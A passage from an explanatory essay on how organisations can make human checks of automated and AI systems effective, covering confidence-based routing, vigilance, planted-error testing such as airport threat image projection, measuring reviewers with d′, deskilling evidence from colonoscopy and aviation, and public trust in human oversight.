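Wang's *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured this problem in three small language models that answered numerical questions about company accounts. Each model answered each question eight more times, and its original answer counted as confident if all eight agreed with it. On the larger of two question sets, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong. For one model, Qwen3-8B, confident errors made up nearly two-thirds of all errors.

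A company would rarely pay to ask every question eight more times, so the study also tested cheaper signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answer. Reviewing the 20% of answers that looked least certain caught 32% to 38% of all errors, but only 7% to 25% of the confident errors. Reviewing a random 20% would have caught about 20% of each. For Llama-3.1-8B, reviewing the least certain answers caught only 7% to 11% of the confident errors, which are the hardest to notice, so random selection would have caught more of them.

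A *probe*, a simple classifier based on the model's internal activity, did better with the same amount of review, catching 38% to 45% of all errors and 26% to 40% of the confident ones. But a probe trained on one set of financial questions worked poorly on the other, and a company needs access to the model's internals to use one. The study did not test larger models, which may behave differently.

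An organisation that uses routing should therefore also review a random sample of the confident answers. Routing should also help reviewers stay attentive to some extent, because errors are more common among the cases they see. With the routing assumed earlier for the example machine, a reviewer would find an error in about 1 in 1,300 cases instead of 1 in 10,000, which is still very rare.

### Shape the task

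Removing the checker's other duties is the best-supported change to the task. In the 1993 flight simulation, people with no other duties caught nearly all of the automation's failures, while those with other duties caught a third. However, this means paying someone who seldom acts. Bored people also find their own distractions, as drivers do, and cameras can detect only some of them.

Short shifts should help because most of the decline in vigilance comes in the first half hour. It is reasonable to infer from those experiments that watchers should change every 20 or 30 minutes, but this makes handovers more frequent. Bainbridge's plant operators got a feel for the process before taking over, and such short shifts would leave little time for that. Short shifts therefore suit self-contained work, such as reading X-rays, better than monitoring a process that develops over hours. They also don't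 address the complacency that comes from long experience with a reliable machine.

Returning a task to manual control from time to time may help people stay attentive. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft while automation monitored its engines. Some participants took over the engine task for 10 minutes halfway through the experiment, and they noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. This worked both when everyone in a group took over at a fixed time and when only those who had been monitoring poorly did so. The experiment lasted 90 minutes, so it can't show whether the benefit would last through months of work.

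Manual control can be dangerous if the machine is much better at the job. Suppose the checker in the running example gets 1% of decisions wrong when working alone. Giving this person 1% of the decisions would add about 100 errors per million, as many as the machine makes in total. It is safer to let people practise in a simulator, or to have the machine make the same decisions separately and hold any decision where the two disagree.

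Varying the machine's reliability also improved monitoring in the laboratory, but nobody should make a safety-critical machine less reliable to keep its checker attentive. Planted errors are a safer way to get some of the same effect.

Designers can also choose how much advice the machine gives. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended an action. However, in an experiment of their own with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues found about as much complacency with an aid that only diagnosed faults as with aids that did more. Withholding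 the recommendation may therefore help, but designers can't depend on it.

### Judge before seeing the machine's answer

If reviewers record a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, the answer cannot influence that first judgement, but they may change their minds once they see it. The dermatologists in the earlier study answered every question alone first, but still gave up many right answers after seeing the AI system's answers.

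An organisation could preserve more of the benefit by investigating every disagreement, even if the reviewer then changes their mind. In that study, this would have flagged at least 48 of the system's 92 errors, while the dermatologists' final answers corrected only 31. It would also have flagged 171 correct answers, so the organisation would need a good way to settle the disagreements.

When the machine is very reliable, false flags can far outnumber real errors. Even a reviewer who is wrong in 1% of cases would raise about 100 false flags for every error the example machine makes. The reviewer also has to redo the whole job, which removes most of the savings from automation. Judging first is therefore most practical for a small number of doubtful cases, with evidence from outside the machine to settle disagreements.

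### Prepare people for failures

People check a machine more carefully if they have seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues summarise two studies from 2008 by Bahner and others in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and suggested repairs, and the researchers recorded whether participants verified each diagnosis against the system's readings. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in the other. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, verified its diagnoses less thoroughly.

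Most people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked all the necessary readings, so training that makes people check more addresses the main cause. It may not help someone who looks at the right reading but fails to take it in, which Manzey and colleagues also observed. They found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable service did, but the effect probably fades during long periods without failures. The programmers who reviewed AI agents' code seemed to become less careful after a single success.

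Failure training is cheap if the organisation already has a simulator. Trainers should include silent failures and plausible wrong answers, because a trainee who has practised only with blank screens and loud alarms may learn to expect a warning.

Making people accountable can also help, depending on what they are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. But in an earlier experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found no significant effect of making airline pilots accountable, though pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more. Professionals may have less room to improve, or an experimenter's instructions may matter little to them. Accountability could also make people overrule the machine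 defensively, so an organisation should count wrong overrides as well as missed errors.

Teaching people about lapses in attention has had mixed results. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment with two-person crews, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems when the machine gave no warning. Many physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after the 20-hour course. Training is therefore a poor substitute for removing other duties or providing independent evidence.

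### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

An AI agent can take many actions in quick succession and ask its user to approve each one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this kind of oversight wears down the attention and skill it requires. The paper collects proposals from research on automation and interface design for preventing this, but it is a position paper and does not test them on people who oversee agents. The table compares some of the proposals with evidence from other settings.

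| Proposal | Evidence from other settings |
|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the agent's | Dermatologists who did this still gave up many right answers |
| Do the task regularly without the machine | Better monitoring after 10 minutes of manual control in a simulation |
| Take breaks and rotate tasks | Consistent with vigilance experiments |
| Review related actions together as a batch | None cited here |
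| Answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval | None cited here |
| Keep reviewers separate from those who benefit from approval | None cited here |

Limiting which actions need approval seems the most promising option, because it reduces the number of requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent take routine actions within fixed limits, having software check whatever doesn't require judgement, and saving people's attention for actions with serious consequences. This is also a form of routing, but it uses the possible harm instead of the machine's confidence, so a person can catch a confident error if the action is serious enough. The approach fails if many small actions add up to a harmful one, which is a reason to review related actions together.

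Some of the proposals have drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that discourage them from relying too much on AI. Tracking how long reviewers spend on each case can reveal fading attention, but it is also workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it can get around it by waiting before they click.

Reviewers also need a reason to care about the work. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses, settle borderline grades or pick tests that were enjoyable to mark.

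The participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the system reached its grades, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues drew 12 design considerations from these wishes and a theory of what makes work satisfying. The groups' own designs were paper prototypes, so the workshops identified what reviewers want but didn't test whether it would help them catch more errors. Satisfying reviewers and catching errors may conflict, since the tests reviewers most enjoy marking are not necessarily the ones the system got wrong.

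### Two ways to spend the same time

Suppose the organisation in the running example has about 16,700 hours of review time per million decisions. Reviewers could spend one minute on every decision while seeing the machine's answer. Allowing for their deference to the machine, they would catch 39% to 58% of the errors, and total harm would be 92 to 111, compared with 100 for the machine alone.

Or it could send them only the 20% of decisions the machine is least confident about and give them five minutes for each. They would have no other duties, record their own judgement first and use outside evidence to settle disagreements. If they still wrongly overruled 1 in 10,000 correct decisions, that would be about 20 wrong overrides, which count as 10 harms. The table shows total harm per million decisions for different catch rates and qualities of routing.

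| Share of errors in the reviewed 20% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 72%, as in the evidence inference test | 74 | 45 |
| 35%, as in the tests on company accounts | 93 | 79 |
| 20%, no better than random | 100 | 92 |

Routing is the better choice if the machine's confidence is reasonably informative and the extra time makes reviewers more independent. If its confidence is uninformative, even excellent reviewers would barely improve on the machine. Reviewers may also wrongly override the machine more often in doubtful cases. If wrong overrides were five times as common, every total in the table would rise by 40, and only the best combination would still be safer than the machine alone. Reviewers should therefore be able to hold a decision and ask for more evidence without reversing it.

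Before it chooses, the organisation needs to know which row of the table applies to it. Auditing confident decisions would be slow, because even 100,000 of them would contain only about eight errors with the weaker routing and three or four with the better. It would be quicker to start with errors that have already come to light, for example through complaints, and look up how confident the machine was each time. If it was usually confident, routing by confidence would have missed most of them.

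## Test the checkers and keep their skill

An organisation needs to know how many of the machine's errors its checkers catch, however it arranges the work. These errors are too rare to measure this in normal use. The checker in the running example would see only about one a month, so collecting a few dozen would take years, and the organisation would learn about missed errors only if they came to light some other way.

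Planted errors solve both problems. The organisation chooses how many to plant and knows where each one is, so it can count how many the checker misses as well as how many the checker catches. If it plants an error in one decision in 100, the same checker, at one decision a minute, will meet 30 of them in about 50 hours. Schwaninger and Wales point out in *One year later* that the idea predates airport security, and they quote a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

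### Fictional weapons in baggage X-rays

Airports have used planted errors on the largest scale. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the image was planted. If so, the system removes it and the screener examines the bag again. If not, staff search the bag.

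Under European Union rules, screeners who catch too few planted images must take more training and pass a test before they return to work. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has a similar rule and reviews the results every month.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of passing nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their planted-image score.

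However, screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. Planted-image scores are therefore better for comparing screeners or tracking them over time than for estimating how many real weapons they would catch.

Airports also plant images to keep screeners alert, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. It is less clear how well this works. At one airport, the catch rate for planted images rose to about 90% over four years, but screeners may have learned to recognise the images, because it had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Every screener saw planted images, so there was no comparison group.

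### What planted errors can't test

Checkers may recognise a planted error because it looks artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 X-ray images from their own airport to which software had added a weapon. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 34% of these planted images looked unrealistic. Some showed a weapon passing through another object, and others showed one in an implausible place, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Images looked unrealistic in 65% of cases when the weapon was added to loose items in a tray, but in only 8% when it was added to a bag.

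A screener who learns to spot these flaws will score well without getting any better at finding weapons. Test designers should therefore ask a few experienced checkers to try to tell planted errors from real ones. If the checkers can tell them apart, the test scores will be too high.

Planted errors also resemble faults that somebody has already thought of. A bank can plant forged payslips in its loan files and count how many its reviewers catch, but this does little to show whether they would catch a type of fraud that nobody at the bank has imagined. Errors from real incidents and near misses make a test more realistic, though they are still known errors.

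A third difficulty is that planting errors changes the job. In the running example, planting an error in one of every 100 decisions would make errors about 100 times as common as they naturally are. The resulting score measures how well checkers do when they expect errors fairly often. If the organisation tests them for a month and then stops, it can't assume they will keep doing as well.

The organisation also has to remove every planted error before it can do harm. This is easy when the error is a weapon added to an X-ray image, because the weapon isn't in the actual bag. A false payment instruction is more dangerous, since a reviewer who misses it may release real money. The system should give planted cases a mark that reviewers can't see, and block them automatically whatever the reviewer decides. Where that is impossible, as in a moving car, the organisation should run the test in a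 simulator.

Removing the error can create another risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image. But if something looks like a weapon and the system did not plant it, it may be real. Covert tests with real objects help correct this habit and also test the searches that follow an alarm.

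Finally, someone has to make sure that the testing continues. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Aviation Security* (2016) found that nearly 14% of American airports submitted no planted-image results in 2013. TSA blamed this largely on new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, which had led it to switch the planted images off for long periods. It had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. In related testimony, GAO said TSA had also found the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable.

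### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose a checker catches 24 of 30 planted errors. The best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, but the 95% range runs from roughly 61% to 92%. In the running example, with wrong overrides at 1 in 10,000, total harm would be 89 per million decisions at the low end of that range and 58 at the high end, compared with 100 for the machine alone. If the planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones, 30 are enough to show that this check helps, but not whether it prevents a tenth of the harm or two-fifths.

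Halving the uncertainty range around a measured catch rate takes four times as many errors. To measure a catch rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, an organisation needs about 250 planted errors. If it plants an error in one of every 100 decisions, a full-time checker would see that many in about ten weeks, but would take about 20 years to see 250 natural errors.

Comparing individual checkers also takes many tests, because some of the difference between their scores is due to chance. Researchers measure this with *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Buser and colleagues use 0.7 as the minimum for comparing groups, and recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory training.

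If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This equation, the Spearman–Brown formula, matched the airport's data well. Under the formula, doubling the length of a test raises its reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. On average, screeners had to see 125 planted images for the test's reliability to reach 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9.

The number of images needed to reach 0.8 rose over the four years, to 324 in the last six months, when 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that. By then most screeners were catching nearly all the images, so their scores were too close together to separate good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger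 had already recommended pooling data until the sample is large enough to assess a screener. An organisation with few planted errors can still use the results for the whole team, but it shouldn't use them to discipline anyone.

### Score false alarms as well

Someone who rejects every decision will catch every planted error, so a catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms. In the terms used here, a false alarm is a wrong override. The *sensitivity index*, d′, combines the two:

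d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the catch rate, and z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.64 for 5%. The index is the sensitivity from the discussion of vigilance, which measures how far apart the bell curves for correct decisions and errors are.

Suppose one checker catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of correct decisions, while another catches 90% and rejects 30%. The second checker catches more errors only by objecting more often, and is worse at telling errors from correct decisions, with a d′ of 1.8 compared with 2.5 for the first. Training might help this person, while someone with a high d′ and too many false alarms may just need to be told to intervene less readily.

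A small test can't measure a very low false-alarm rate. By the rule of three, even 30,000 correct decisions with no wrong override would only show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. Ordinary work with a reliable machine provides plenty of correct decisions, so the organisation can investigate every override there and count the wrong ones. It can reserve planted errors for measuring the catch rate.

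This requires records that distinguish between kinds of override. Buser and colleagues could not score false alarms because the airport's system recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, including many they had rejected for good reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

### Separate the person's skill from the machine's

Checkers often use an automated aid, such as software that scans computer code for faults, so a good score with the aid may be mostly due to the aid. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, suggest testing the same people with and without the aid on new cases whose answers are known.

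They compare squared values of d′ because the squares add when two sources of evidence are independent. In their hypothetical example, people catch 50.0% of errors alone and 91.1% with the aid, with a false-alarm rate of 5% both times. Their d′ is 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the aid. The squares are 2.71 and 8.96, so the person contributes 2.71 and the aid contributes the remaining 6.25.

The organisation can then test the aid alone on the same cases. If the aid's squared d′ is also 6.25, people are gaining as much from it as they can. If it is higher, some of the aid's evidence overlaps with people's own, or they are using the aid badly, perhaps by deferring to it when it is wrong. An aid that reports only a pass or fail also loses some of its evidence before anyone sees it.

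The experiment with coloured dots shows how large this gap can be. If participants made both kinds of mistake equally often, their accuracy of 84% alone corresponds to a squared value of about 4.0, and their accuracy of 90% with the aid corresponds to about 6.6, a gain of 2.6. The aid's own accuracy of 93% corresponds to 8.7, so participants gained only about 30% of what it could have given them.

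Retesting the aid on current work can also reveal a silent failure. If the aid's d′ falls, the work may have changed in a way the aid can't handle, even though the aid still produces answers.

These tests need to be fairly large too. With 100 errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ in Gan and Gan's example is about 0.25, so the 95% range for the unaided d′ of 1.645 is about 1.2 to 2.1. Using 400 correct cases reduces the standard error to 0.16. Extra correct cases help a lot because false alarms are uncommon, so their rate accounts for most of the uncertainty.

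### Whether doctors lost skill after using AI

A person may pass a test in their first month and fail it after years of relying on a machine. Some of the best-known evidence about this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. One measure of their performance is the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma.

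*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to spot growths. From then on, the system was on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

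Before they began using the AI system, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the system was off, they found them in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

However, the researchers did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of patients had come for a colonoscopy, or how long the doctors had spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds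 that the time of year could have made a difference.

The results with AI are a further reason for doubt. On days when the system was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. AI raised detection in most randomised trials, so if the drop is real, either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

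It would also be surprising if doctors with an average of 28 years' experience lost much skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue that such doctors' skills would probably not change much in that time, though they do so to rule out other trends. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have been looking less carefully on the days without it, as the researchers also suggest.

Later studies have not found a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

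| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Adjusted for differences between patients, their results after using it were about the same as before. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, but a fall from 28% to about 23% is within the range of uncertainty. The study also excluded smaller polyps.

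Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect might therefore be temporary. This matters for any checker whose automated aid comes and goes, since their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues report that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, although growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better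 colonoscopies.

Together, these studies suggest that a large, permanent loss of skill within months or a few years is unlikely. They don't settle whether people try less hard when their usual aid is off, and they can't show what happens over a whole career. Gan and Gan propose a stronger study design, in which an organisation introduces an aid to its teams in random order and tests everyone without it at regular intervals.

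### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Casner and others (2014), as summarised by Gan and Gan, found that pilots kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills needed to fly by hand, such as tracking their position without a map display. Research on other kinds of work has also found that cognitive skills fade faster without use than physical ones. This is a concern for checking, which depends mostly on noticing and diagnosing problems.

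Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. In tests of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a precise approach by hand than total flight experience was. The pilots were not assigned different amounts of practice, so those who practised more may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a checker's years of service.

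In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. An organisation that tells its checkers to practise should record whether they do.

Some American rules set a minimum:

| Job | Required practice | If the person falls short |
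|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor operator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months | 40 hours of shift work under supervision |
| Airline pilot | Three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days | May not fly as a pilot for the airline until requalified |
| Airport screener | No gap of 15 days or more in the screening task | Return-to-duty training |

These rules are easy to enforce, but they measure activity rather than skill. Someone can complete seven quiet shifts in a control room without diagnosing a fault. Reactor operators therefore also take an annual operating test and practise specified emergencies, using a simulator where necessary.

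Gan and Gan suggest a similar combination for other checkers: a minimum amount of work without the automated aid, a regular test without it, and supervision for anyone who falls below the standard. They would base the minimum on the catch rate the organisation needs, not a number of hours. Checkers could practise and take tests on old cases with known answers, without putting the machine's current decisions at risk.

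### When a better aid leaves people weaker

Bainbridge expected automation to erode the skill people need to take over from it. In Gan and Gan's model, this could happen even in an organisation that foresees the problem and pays for all the harm its errors cause.

In the model, people check for errors with an automated aid that sometimes stops working. Their skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice and training, which take time to have an effect. The organisation spends the amount that minimises its total expected cost, including the cost of missed errors. A better aid leaves fewer errors for people to catch, so extra skill is worth less while the aid works, and the organisation spends less on practice and training.

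The next table gives the results for three aids after a long period without a breakdown. The results come from a model with invented settings, not from measurements of real people. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout, and the length of a period is arbitrary.

| Automated aid | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with aid | When aid first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
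|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

People with the best aid catch nearly all errors while it works. Once the aid fails, they catch only 21.5%, while people who had the weakest aid still catch 75.0%. Retraining starts at once and closes most of the gap within ten periods, but it comes too late for the first errors.

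Over a long history that includes breakdowns, the organisation with the best aid still misses fewer errors (8.8%) than the organisation with the weakest aid (15.0%). The danger is greater if errors are more common during breakdowns. For example, a software update might both disable the aid and introduce new faults, or an attacker might wait for the aid to fail.

An organisation can guard against this by requiring that people always be able to catch at least half the errors without the aid. In the model, this adds about 15% to the total cost with the best aid and nothing with the other two, where people already meet the requirement. If people start with the same skill under all three aids, the best aid is still the cheapest, even with the extra training included. The organisation can therefore have both the better aid and reasonably skilled people, but it has to fund the training deliberately.

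People can also object more readily during a breakdown. If those who used the best aid accept false alarms in 20% of correct cases instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%. This is useful if a false alarm only delays a decision, but dangerous if it reverses a correct one.

The model assumes that the person and the aid provide independent evidence and that everyone knows when the aid has failed. These assumptions may not hold elsewhere. The model's main result is guaranteed without further conditions only when the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. In the running example, where wrong overrides are far rarer, improving the aid would be certain to reduce investment in skill only if the aid already caught at least half the errors with little human help. Some aids make expertise more valuable, for instance by showing details that only an expert can interpret.

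### How much skill to keep in reserve

Retraining people after an aid breaks down leaves a gap before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan use an example to show how much extra skill people would need in reserve to cover that gap. In their example, the job requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to help.

People who start with exactly 1 meet the requirement when the breakdown begins, but their skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 over the next three periods. To have a skill of 1 at the last of those points, they must start with:

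1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

They then fall from 1.372 to 1.235, 1.111 and 1.000, just as the new training begins to help. If a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods, the starting level must be the required level divided by q^(L−1). The 10% loss and the four-period delay are illustrative assumptions, not empirical findings.

Skill here means the part of the squared d′ that comes from training, so 37% more skill does not raise the catch rate by 37%. With the model's other settings, people who must always catch at least 50% of errors need to start at about 60%. If they start at 50%, they fall to about 41% by the fourth period.

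An organisation needs a smaller reserve if training already under way will finish during the breakdown, if qualified people are available from elsewhere, or if checking by hand restores some skill. It may need no reserve if it can safely stop the machine or hold the machine's decisions until the aid is working again.

Otherwise the organisation has to measure how quickly its own checkers lose skill. In Gan and Gan's model, people with the middle aid would lose about 0.37 of their squared d′ in one period without practice. A test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases has a standard error of about 0.8, so it would usually miss a loss of that size. The organisation would have to pool results from many checkers or wait longer between tests. Until it has those results, it should assume that skill fades faster than it hopes.

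## Judge whether the check earns the trust people place in it

Tests like these show an organisation how much its checkers add, but patients, passengers and loan applicants seldom see the results. They usually know only that a person is involved, which makes many of them more willing to accept a machine. A check can therefore lead people to trust a system more without giving them more reason to.

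### Patients and doctors

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a worrying rash. A booth would photograph it and an AI model would give an initial diagnosis. Each person chose between two versions of the visit six times, and the researchers varied the details at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a visit.

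| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
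| Approval by the US drug and device regulator | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

People chose visits with a clinician roughly 59% of the time and visits without one 41%. But they read only that a clinician would be present, not whether the clinician would examine the rash or could change the diagnosis. The 18-point gap therefore measures the appeal of a clinician's presence, whatever the clinician does. In the running example, the organisation could truthfully announce that a person reviews every decision, whether that person lowers total harm from 100 to 60 or raises it to 117.

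Bracic and colleagues set aside the question of which safeguards make medical AI safe, but they advise organisations to consider oversight as a way to increase trust. A hospital could follow that advice without making the AI's diagnoses any safer, by having a clinician present who never looks at them.

In an Australian experiment, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025, *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*) asked 802 people eligible for screening to choose between ways of reading their X-rays that gave humans different roles. They liked two human readers with access to the AI's results best, then one reader plus the AI, then an AI that sent only higher-risk scans to specialists, and the AI alone least. They would want their results 10 days sooner to accept the AI in place of one reader, and 39 days sooner to accept the AI alone, which is impossible because the usual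 wait is 14 days.

By the study's estimates, an AI more accurate than all radiologists, rather than 75% of them, would more than make up for the loss of one reader but offset only about half of the dislike of AI reading alone. These are averages across respondents with different views. About 40% cared mainly about accuracy and had no clear objection to AI alone, while another 42% strongly opposed it.

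Only 21% of respondents already knew that two radiologists read each scan. Most respondents therefore wanted to keep a check they had just learned about, and few can have had any idea how many cancers the second reader finds.

Other research also shows that people like having a doctor involved but care a great deal about results. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, found that most patients preferred a doctor who uses AI to a doctor or AI alone. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments with patients, clinicians and the public. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 applications covered. An organisation with a very reliable machine may therefore win a good deal of trust by publishing evidence of the machine's accuracy.

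### Passengers and pilots

Most people say they would not board an airliner without a pilot. Stewart and Harris (2019), in *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, cite surveys in which 10.5% of people would in 2003 and 34.8% would in 2015. In *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), 23% of 312 respondents were willing. But when asked to suppose that pilotless aircraft had a better safety record than piloted ones, 78% said they would be likely or highly likely to fly on one. Much of the respondents' reluctance seems to have been doubt about safety, which a good record could reduce. Nearly all of them were under 35, so older passengers may feel differently.

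In *Indian and American Consumer Perceptions of Cockpit Configuration Policy*, participants from both countries strongly opposed having both pilots control the aircraft from the ground.

Surveys about removing just one of the two pilots give very different results. *Would You Fly On A Plane With Only One Pilot?* (Petersen, 2023) reports a poll in which 89% of Australians said they would feel less safe with one pilot instead of two or more. A pilots' association, whose members' jobs are at stake, released the poll. *Measuring willingness to fly onboard aircraft equipped with two pilots* (Hanaran, Angelo and colleagues, 2024) measured 254 online participants' willingness to fly under three arrangements. The average ratings were 1.01 for two pilots, 0.97 for one pilot with ordinary automation and 0.96 for one pilot with AI, and the differences were not statistically significant. These participants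 typically flew six to ten times a year, which may have made them less nervous. The poll's wording probably mattered too, since asking people whether they would feel less safe draws attention to danger.

Passengers may also want a second pilot for reasons unrelated to checking the autopilot. In Stewart and Harris's focus groups, people worried that a lone pilot might have a heart attack, get tired on a long flight or crash the aircraft deliberately, as a Germanwings pilot did in 2015. Some also mentioned that a second person could check decisions. But a better way of catching the autopilot's errors would not address most of these fears.

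### Decisions by public authorities

People also tend to prefer human involvement when the state makes decisions about them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which people considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate, but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports experiments on child protection with 3,245 Finnish citizens and 842 senior public administrators. Both groups saw automated decisions as more legitimate when people kept some discretion and when the process was transparent. The effects were larger among the administrators, who may have been more willing to trust the discretion of people like themselves.

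However, people do not always prefer more human involvement. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in the UK to choose between systems for processing visas and parking permits. Participants generally preferred more human involvement, but they preferred less when parking officials had a lot of discretion. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports that the 2,143 participants worried about human bias as well as AI bias, and that cost and accuracy mattered more to them than human involvement.

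Horvath and colleagues had also expected a human check to make people more forgiving of a system's faults, such as inaccuracy or high cost, but they found little evidence of this. This is encouraging because it suggests that the public does not excuse a bad system just because a human checks it, at least when a survey describes the system's faults, though people seldom get such a description in real life.

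### What people say and what they do

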